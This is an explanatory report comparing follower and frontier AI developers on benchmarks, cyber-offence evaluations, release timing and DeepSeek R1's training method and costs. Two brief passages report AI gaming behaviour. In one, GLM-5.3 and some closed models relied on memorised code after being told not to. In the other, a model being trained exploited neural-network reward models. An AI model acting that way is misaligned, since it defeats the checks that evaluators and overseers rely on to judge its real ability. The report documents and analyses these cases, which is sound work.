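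V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-style science problems. It was within five points on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. It was 14 to 17 points behind on the other three tests, including both held-out ones.

Part of this pattern could come from saturation, to which odds are less sensitive than percentage points. By these scores, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 1.3 times V4 Pro's on FrontierScience, 1.5 times on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 times on GPQA Diamond. They are 4.4 times V4 Pro's on ARC-AGI-2, 4.5 times on PortBench and 5.2 times on CTF-Archive-Diamond, so the difference between the two sets of tests remains. (All these ratios are lower than 12 to 1, at least partly because each test mixes easy and hard questions, which brings the models' average odds closer together.)

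### How CAISI chose its tests

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, the Secretary of Commerce announced that "American AI dominates". Readers could reasonably ask whether CAISI might choose tests that suit American models. CAISI says it committed to the test suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results.

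This means CAISI didn't drop tests on which DeepSeek did well, but it may still have chosen a suite that was likely to favour American models from the start. CAISI knew where DeepSeek was weak before it evaluated V4 Pro. In the September 2025 evaluation, it had found that DeepSeek's deficit was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Outsiders also couldn't examine PortBench in detail, because CAISI had not yet published a full description of it.

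The estimate also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gives the five domains equal weight and splits each domain's weight equally among its tests. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond are each the only test in their domain, so each gets a fifth of the total weight, while PortBench, one of two in its domain, gets a tenth. V4 Pro did worst on these three tests, which together make up half of the total. If all nine tests had equal weight, these three would make up a third, and V4 Pro would probably come out somewhat less than eight months behind.

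CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 performs about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That gap is two months shorter than in the previous evaluation, of V4 Pro, but some of the difference probably comes from a change in the tests. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, from the benchmarks behind its overall score. On seven of the eight tests that CAISI gave to both models, their scores were within about two percentage points of each other. The exception was the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond, on which GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro 32%.

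Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. The model scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6. These scores don't depend on any weighting. On this test, Z.ai overstated the model's rank by at least one or two Anthropic releases.

### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking ability separately. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag at four to seven months. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

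The range of four to seven months covers two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, from problems for a technically minded novice to problems for an expert, with five attempts at each. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

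The second kind is a simulated company network that the model must take over in a long sequence of steps. AISI's main example, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier in hacking. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has few such networks. It also made little effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly overestimated both lags.

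CAISI's separate cyber score for GLM-5.2 agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on cyber, which puts it four months behind, compared with six months overall.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured 21% for GLM-5.2, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. Scores from the two reports are only roughly comparable, because GLM-5.2's score differed between them.

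On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months. K3's overall cyber score had a wide margin of error because it came from ExploitBench alone.

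Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, estimated the model's lag at about four months. In October, Barry found a lag of six to seven months using a version of ECI that covers only hacking.

These two figures may describe the same result. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the best open-weight model as level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago" in the 23 October issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Counting back from that date gives late March or April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3 came out. If Barry counted from October, the extra two months are the time between GLM-5.3's release and the newsletter.

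Anthropic's own comparison also puts GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the two models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, and according to The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a company would not normally exaggerate a rival's results. However, Anthropic was arguing that GLM-5.3's release had made dangerous skills widely available, and a high score supports that argument.

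Later comparisons are less exact. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. In November, the evaluation company Vals tested a DeepSeek model against GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report in WIRED, reports that DeepSeek's model achieved 73% of the objectives and OpenAI's achieved 81%.

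The best closed models have improved since then. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's newest and best-defended simulated network in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The article gives results only for OpenAI's models, so it doesn't show how far behind followers are at this level of ability.

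### Why are followers weaker on unfamiliar tests?

Followers may do worse on such tests for several reasons, which predict different results. If they train towards known tests, they should do worse on secret questions than on public ones that test the same skill. If their training data are narrower, they should do worse on any unusual skill, whether or not the questions are public. If they struggle with long tasks, their scores should depend more on a task's length than on its secrecy. If they are short of computing power, they should score lower on nearly every test.

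The closest comparison between a public and a secret test is in programming. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and PortBench, which is secret, with the same basic agent software. GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 36 points behind on PortBench. This favours the first explanation but isn't conclusive, because rewriting a whole program, as PortBench requires, may also take longer than repairing a fault in an existing one. CAISI allowed twice as much text for PortBench.

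There is more direct evidence that GLM-5.3 had seen some of its test material before. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, yet memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. But Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models. Memorisation can lengthen the lag on secret tests only if followers rely on it more than leaders do, and the 80% figure does not show that.

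CAISI found a subtler sign of preparation. It ran the mathematics contests for GLM-5.2 with a special instruction from Z.ai about how to lay out the answer, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A model that can solve a problem should not need a particular layout to do so. The drop suggests that Z.ai trained the model for a specific test format, although part of it could come from marking software that failed to recognise correct answers.

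Secrecy can't fully explain V4 Pro's deficits, because the largest was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose challenges are public. GPT-5.5's odds of solving them were more than five times V4 Pro's. DeepSeek's technical report doesn't include that benchmark, ARC-AGI-2 or PortBench, so DeepSeek may have had little reason to train for them. V4 Pro's results therefore depend at least as much on whether DeepSeek reports a test as on whether the questions are secret, as one would expect if DeepSeek had concentrated on a limited range of skills.

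Z.ai's progress in hacking fits this too. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it specifically for hacking tasks. In its launch announcement, quoted by KrASIA, Z.ai instead called these abilities "emergent", meaning they were a by-product of training on code. Either way, a follower improved quickly in one area by choosing what to train on, and there is no reason to expect equal gains elsewhere. Training on a leader's outputs could also make a model's skills uneven, because the follower copies the leader only in the areas it asks about.

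The evidence on long tasks comes mainly from hacking. AISI put GLM-5.2's lag at four months on short tasks and almost seven months on The Last Ones, a long task. The model kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI could not determine whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Vals found a similar pattern. In its harder scenario, where the model had to break into one company's network to reach another's, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. That is a gap of 19 percentage points, compared with 8 on the whole test.

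The pattern also appears on tests that followers could have prepared for. In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was half a point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a public test of general knowledge, and ahead of it on one mathematics contest. But on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises that models attempt using software tools, Kimi scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%.

But weakness on long tasks does not explain poor results on short ones. V4 Pro did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of small puzzles. The seven-month lag on Epoch AI's furniture test is another example. That test asks about 60 photographs and requires no long plan, and it was new, so developers had little chance to prepare for it. Narrower training better explains this lag, because the leading Chinese developers compete on text and code, and reasoning about photographs is a different skill.

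FrontierSWE, which tests models on difficult software projects, is a counterexample among long tasks. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second on it, behind Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. The test ranks each model together with the software around it, so it is weaker evidence than a test that gives every model the same tools. Still, GLM-5.3 could keep a long task going in programming, where Z.ai has put most of its effort, so a general inability to do long tasks is unlikely.

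Computing power is the hardest explanation to test. McGuire credits American restrictions on chip sales with much of the US lead and points out that DeepSeek did not have enough chips to offer V4 Pro to most of its customers. That shortage cannot have directly affected CAISI's scores, because CAISI ran the model on chips it rented itself and gave every model the same budget. A smaller training budget could have lowered the scores, but it would not alone explain why V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but far behind it in abstract puzzles. Limited computing power could still be an underlying cause, because a developer with few chips can train its model in fewer skills during post-training and has good reason to choose the ones that appear in public benchmarks.

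## How far apart are the leading laboratories, and what do unreleased models hide?

xAI trained Grok 3 on about a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek used for R1. Grok 3 came out four weeks after R1, and the two models have almost the same ECI score. A shortage of chips therefore can't be the only thing that keeps a developer behind the frontier. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have all spent long periods as followers, and their lags show how long catching up takes for developers with plenty of money.

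### Who has led, and for how long

Epoch AI has identified the model with the highest ECI score on each date since GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, including Claude 3 Opus, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But Epoch AI counts models, and about half the time OpenAI was overtaking itself. On the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, the lead passed from one company to another nine times:

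| Company in the lead | From | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | At least 84 |

OpenAI led for 80% of the time between the first and last dates in the table. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 still led when Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September, and by then it had led for longer than any other model since o1.

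OpenAI stayed in front for six or seven months at a time, but its rivals usually matched each leading model sooner than that. They needed 98 days to match o1, 103 to match GPT-5, 96 to match GPT-5.4 Pro and 47 to match GPT-5.5 Pro. The exception is o3, which no other company matched for 216 days, although xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 84. OpenAI caught up faster than its rivals did. Both times Google took the lead, OpenAI took it back in just over three weeks, which is too short a time to develop a model from scratch, so it must have had its next one nearly ready.

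Many of these leads are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and Epoch AI has ranked Claude Fable 5 both above and below GPT-5.5 Pro. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had placed Fable 5 one point ahead. In the table used to calculate the seven-week median, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points. By September Fable 5 was ahead again, by 0.8 points.

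The lead has moved again since then. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes in the leading company up to November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points. Epoch AI's trend line, extended from the September data, put the frontier at about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% band that reached just over 174. Fable 5.2 is therefore near the top of the band and six points above the trend, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the usual pace. Some of this gap may come from revised scores, since Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* now gives that model 152 points, two more than in September. The order also depends on the index. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, at about 40% of the cost per task.

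### How xAI and Meta caught up and fell back

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. Meta had been making language models for longer, and its Llama 3.1 405B was close to the frontier in July 2024. The table below shows how both companies did later, based on Epoch AI's September scores. The lags are backward-looking and count models from every developer.

| Model | Date | ECI | Best score that day | Lag in months |
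|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2, December version (xAI) | 12 December 2024 | 130.8 | 136.6 | 3.0 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 17 February 2025 | 139.1 | 142.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.6 | 6.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 146.9 | 147.5 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 17 February 2026 | 152.1 | 156.2 | 3.0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | 152.6 | 158.6 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 8 July 2026 | 153.9 | 162.5 | 6.9 |
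| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 9 July 2026 | 154.3 | 162.5 | 6.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 5 August 2026 | 155.2 | 162.5 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 12 August 2026 | 156.2 | 162.5 | 6.2 |

xAI caught up by using an enormous amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2 took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, somewhat more than GPT-4, and that Grok 3 took about 12 times as many. Grok 4 was only 0.6 points below the leader when it came out, well within the margin of error, so xAI had reached the frontier about two years after its founding. It stayed level for 29 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.

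Some of xAI's rivals needed far less compute for similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week after Grok 3 and scored almost three points more with about a tenth of the training compute. GPT-5 scored three points more than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the compute, though Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative. xAI compares better with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out ten days after Grok 3 and scored 1.4 points less with slightly more training compute. xAI was at least as good as OpenAI at building a very large model, but the gains in early 2025 were coming from reasoning.

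Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick with 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute and less than a hundredth of Grok 3's. DeepSeek-V3 had reached the same score three months earlier with about 50% more compute. Maverick was efficient by that comparison, and it was nearly seven months behind at least partly because Meta used so little compute to train it.

After Llama 4, Meta started again with a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a team that Alexandr Wang put together in the summer of 2025. Its first model, Muse Spark, came out a year after Llama 4 and scored 19.5 points higher. The frontier rose by 14 points in that time, so Meta cut its lag by about two months. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for Muse Spark, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from new people and how much from larger training runs. Training cost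 estimates also leave out salaries, failed experiments and the price of the chips, so they understate what both companies paid to catch up.

Neither xAI nor Meta kept the ground it had gained. By July 2026 both were almost seven months behind, and their August releases recovered less than a month of that. In mid-August the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 162.5 and 161.7, followed by those from Moonshot (157.3), Google (157.1), Alibaba (156.4), xAI (156.2), and DeepSeek and Meta (both 155.2). The six followers were within about two points of one another, which is roughly the margin of error on each score. On this index, closed followers with large budgets were no closer to the frontier than the best Chinese open-weight developers.

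### Finished long before release

All these lags compare release dates, but developers often finish a model months before they release it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months (218 days) before releasing it. GPT-4's lead over Claude 3 Opus was 352 days by release date. Measured by when each model finished training, the lead was 570 days minus the time Anthropic took to release Claude 3 Opus after training it.

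OpenAI's o3 shows how a delay between announcement and release can change which laboratory appears to lead. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. Google's first spell in the lead, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, falls entirely between those dates. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.4 points lower than o3 did on release. If the December version of o3 was already that good, Google led only among released models that spring. However, OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it, and the scores cannot show whether it did.

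A more recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had access to for six weeks before its launch in April 2026. Cloutier and colleagues treat Claude Fable 5, from June, as the public release of Mythos. They assume that training ended in mid-February, 114 days before that release. The mid-February date is a guess, but a reasonable one given when staff began using the model.

Epoch AI's September table has no score for Mythos Preview, so it shows Anthropic taking the lead only in June. At the 161 points scaling01 estimated, the model would have been more than two points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, the leader at the time. If that estimate is right, Anthropic had a better model than any released one by early April at the latest, two months before the table shows it in the lead. Comparing release dates also leaves out models that were never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI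 shelved.

The best evidence on unreleased models comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and saw benchmark scores for models the company had not released. According to Globaia's summary of METR's report, scores on Anthropic's own version of ECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because it includes newer unreleased models. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

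Still, at the faster rate, a short delay can matter more than it used to. If a developer holds back a model for three months, that hides about four points of progress at 15 points a year, and about seven at 29. METR also found a smaller speed-up, 1.4 times instead of 1.9, when it added other companies' models to the trend. This may be because Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, so part of its rapid progress was catching up. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

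### Models that only some people can use

A restricted release can distort a lag estimate even when the release date is clear. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a request sent through its API, the tester got a refusal instead of an answer. The tester could count the refusal as a failure or send the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public, was not available for independent testing.

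A refusal or a fallback tends to lower the leader's score, so followers look closer than they are. The effect is probably small on a general index, because Opus 4.8 is a strong model and handled only one task in twelve. It could be much larger on a test of requests that the safeguards are meant to stop, such as hacking tasks. A fair comparison there uses the version that a company offers to approved customers, as Vals did when it tested DeepSeek's model against GPT-6 Sol Daybreak. Developers may also restrict a model to make it harder to copy, which would affect how fast followers improve as well as how far behind they appear.

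The choice of release date affects followers' measured lag too. xAI announced Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, but Epoch AI dates it to 9 April, when developers could first build it into their own software. Its lag is two months by the earlier date and 3.7 months by the later one. The same problem arises when a developer sells access to an open-weight model before publishing the weights. Raschka dates these models by the release of their weights, which suits someone who wants to download them but adds the time between the two releases to the developer's lag.

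### From four months to nine

If both developers' delays are known, converting a public lag into a lag between finished models takes one line:

lag between finished models = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a leader finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 July, six months later. A follower releases an equally good model on 1 November, so the public lag is four months. If the follower held it for only one month, it finished the model on 1 October, nine months after the leader.

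Only the four-month figure is measured. It is Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models from January to May 2026, and it rises to six months under the strict rule. The six months for the leader are an assumption, although GPT-4 took longer. Replacing them with the 114 days that Cloutier and colleagues suggest for Mythos reduces the nine-month estimate to under seven months.

The assumption that the follower waits only one month before release has the least support. Cloutier and colleagues mention the argument that Moonshot and Z.ai spend less time on safety testing than Anthropic and OpenAI do, but they give no delay for any follower. If leader and follower both wait three months, the delays cancel and the lag stays at four months. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the public lag overstates the real one.

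"Finished" is also a loose term. A developer can keep improving a model between the end of its main training and its release, so the version that existed on 1 January may have been worse than the one customers received in July. The nine months would then overstate how long the follower took to reach the same level.

The public lag will also grow if leaders now release their models sooner after finishing them, even if followers are no slower. GPT-4's delay was 218 days, and the assumed delay for Mythos is 114. If those delays were typical, followers would have gained about three months more on the leaders since 2023 than release dates suggest, assuming their own delays had not changed. Two models from different companies are far too few to show that the delays are typical.

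## How was OpenAI's o1 matched within months?

Within six months of the release of o1-preview, at least six other companies had reasoning models. DeepSeek's is the best documented because the company published the model, the method and eventually the costs.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The announcement was very useful to competitors because it revealed that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to reason step by step, in what researchers call a chain of thought. OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think about each question.

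OpenAI's main example was the AIME mathematics contest. With one attempt at each question on the 2024 contest, GPT-4o solved 9%, o1-preview solved 45%, and the full o1, which OpenAI was not yet ready to release, solved 74%. When o1 made 64 attempts at each question and gave its most frequent answer, it solved 83%.

OpenAI didn't disclose the algorithm, practice problems, rewards or amount of compute it used to train o1. It also hid o1's full chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary written by the model. Its reasons for hiding it were "competitive advantage", user experience and its wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. The announcement included several sample chains of thought, so competitors could see what good reasoning looked like, but they had to guess how OpenAI had produced it. Some thought that o1 must be searching systematically through many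 lines of argument.

### The first reasoning models

| Date | Model | Kind of release | Method published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview and o1-mini | Preview, closed | In outline |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | Preview, chat service only | No |
| November 2024 | Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | Preview, open weights | No |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Full, closed; developers' version dated 17 December | In outline |
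| December 2024 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Experimental, closed | No |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 and R1-Zero | Full, open weights | Yes |
| January 2025 | Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | Full, closed | Yes |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI Grok 3, reasoning mode | Beta, closed | No |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Full, closed | No |

The early previews were reasoning models, but they had not reached o1's level. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on DeepSeek's method, reports that Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50% on AIME, five points more than o1-preview. But o1-mini, which OpenAI had released on the same day as o1-preview, scored 64%. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, Alibaba's model scored 54.5% and o1-preview scored 73%.

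Lockwood notes in *DeepSeek R1* that R1 came out only one month after the version of o1 DeepSeek compared it with. But DeepSeek took longer than a month to build R1, since its own preview was already running in November, before anyone outside OpenAI could use the full o1.

### How DeepSeek taught a model to reason

DeepSeek released its paper with the model in January 2025. *Nature* published a revised version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with more detail on data and costs.

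DeepSeek started with V3-Base, the pre-trained model behind DeepSeek-V3. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek had pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code. It then trained V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and called the result R1-Zero. The only guidance it gave the model was a short instruction to write out its reasoning and then the answer.

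A program marked the model's answers by comparing the final answer with the known solution in mathematics and by running the code on test cases in programming. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A second reward, with the same weight, went to answers that put the reasoning and the result in their proper places. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to mark these problems because, over a long training run, the model tends to find answers that fool such a marker. The method is therefore limited to subjects in which a program can check the result. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts mathematics and code with ordinary chatbot replies, whose quality is partly a matter of taste.

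To turn the rewards into better reasoning, DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards in the group vary. Suppose the model writes four answers, all in the right format, and only the first is correct. The format reward is the same for all four, so it cancels out, leaving rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. If three answers were correct and one wrong, the correct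 ones would get 0.58 each and the wrong one −1.73. Rare successes and rare failures therefore affect the training most. If all four were correct, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question.

The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over the answers:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

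In this formula, ρ is the answer's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising ρ increases the formula's value if A is positive and decreases it if A is negative, so training makes the model more likely to write answers with a positive A and less likely to write the others. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range, which limits the gain from a single lucky answer. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving.

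The usual alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second model of similar size to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This takes extra memory and computing power, and the prediction is hard to make when the model may later revise what it has written. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO therefore reduced the computing and effort required, but a follower could probably have managed without it.

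DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it gave the most frequent of several answers. Its answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not taught the model to check its work like this, but the behaviour was not entirely new, because V3-Base's pre-training data included a significant amount of written-out reasoning, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

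### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English, and the model was weak at following instructions. So DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and added stages of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

DeepSeek first collected several thousand examples by keeping R1-Zero's correct answers, having DeepSeek-V3 tidy them up and asking people to check the results. It then trained the model on these and applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek used that model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with rewards from other neural networks for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek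 used these rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model started to exploit them if it trained on them for longer.

| Version | Latest training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | A few thousand examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1687 | 55.8% |
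| Dev3 | About 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with general rewards | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2029 | 87.6% |

The added stages made R1 much better than R1-Zero on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to ordinary requests. They raised its AIME score by only two points and lowered its GPQA score by four. DeepSeek had thus reached o1's level in contest mathematics with the simplest part of its method, and most of the remaining work went into making the model useful for other things.

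### Did R1 match o1 in January or in May?

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* claimed performance comparable to o1's December version on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME to o1's 79.2%, and its Codeforces rating was 2029 to o1's 2061. o1 led on GPQA Diamond, 75.7% to 71.5%, and on Aider, a code-editing test, 61.7% to 53.3%. Its largest lead was on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, 47% to 30%.

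The AIME result could partly reflect the presence of the questions in R1's training data. DeepSeek removed training text that shared ten-word sequences with its tests, but admits that this would not catch paraphrases. The 2025 contest is a better check because it took place after R1's training. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 questions and o1 solved 12, so the two were still close.

Users also rated R1 highly. On 24 January 2025 it tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. The day after R1's release, Nathan Lambert had already declared it a true replication of o1 in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*. DeepSeek had replicated o1's results, but OpenAI had published too little for anyone to tell whether DeepSeek had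 also replicated the method.

The lag from o1-preview is the familiar 130 days if it ends at the January date, and the 8.5 months that Cloutier and colleagues give if it ends at the May date. Part of the disagreement may be about which o1 they mean. They call the rival model simply o1, but count from the release of o1-preview in September. If R1 had to reach the full o1's score, the count should start in December, when OpenAI released that model, and the lag to the May date is then between five and six months.

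Counting from September is defensible even for the full o1, because OpenAI had already tested a version of it by then. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 130 days after OpenAI reported 74% for a model that nobody outside the company could use. But this comparison covers contest mathematics, one of R1's best subjects.

January is the better date for when R1 matched o1-preview, though o1-preview scored 73% on GPQA Diamond in OpenAI's tests, slightly more than R1. January is also the better date for when R1 matched the full o1 in contest mathematics and programming. It is too early for the full o1 in general, since only R1's May version came within a point of it on ECI.

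### What R1 cost

DeepSeek estimates the cost of turning V3-Base into R1 at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of work on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour rather than actual payments. R1-Zero accounts for $202,000 of this, R1 itself for $82,000 and producing examples for fine-tuning for $10,000. On 512 chips, training took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1, less than twelve days altogether.

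The $294,000 leaves out the cost of V3-Base, the model that this training started from. The final training run for V3 took about $5.5 million in chip time, almost 19 times as much, according to Graphcore Research's *DeepSeek-V3 & DeepSeek-R1 Technical Reports*. Like most such estimates, neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments. For example, DeepSeek had first tried its approach on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, and had worked on two other methods that it abandoned.

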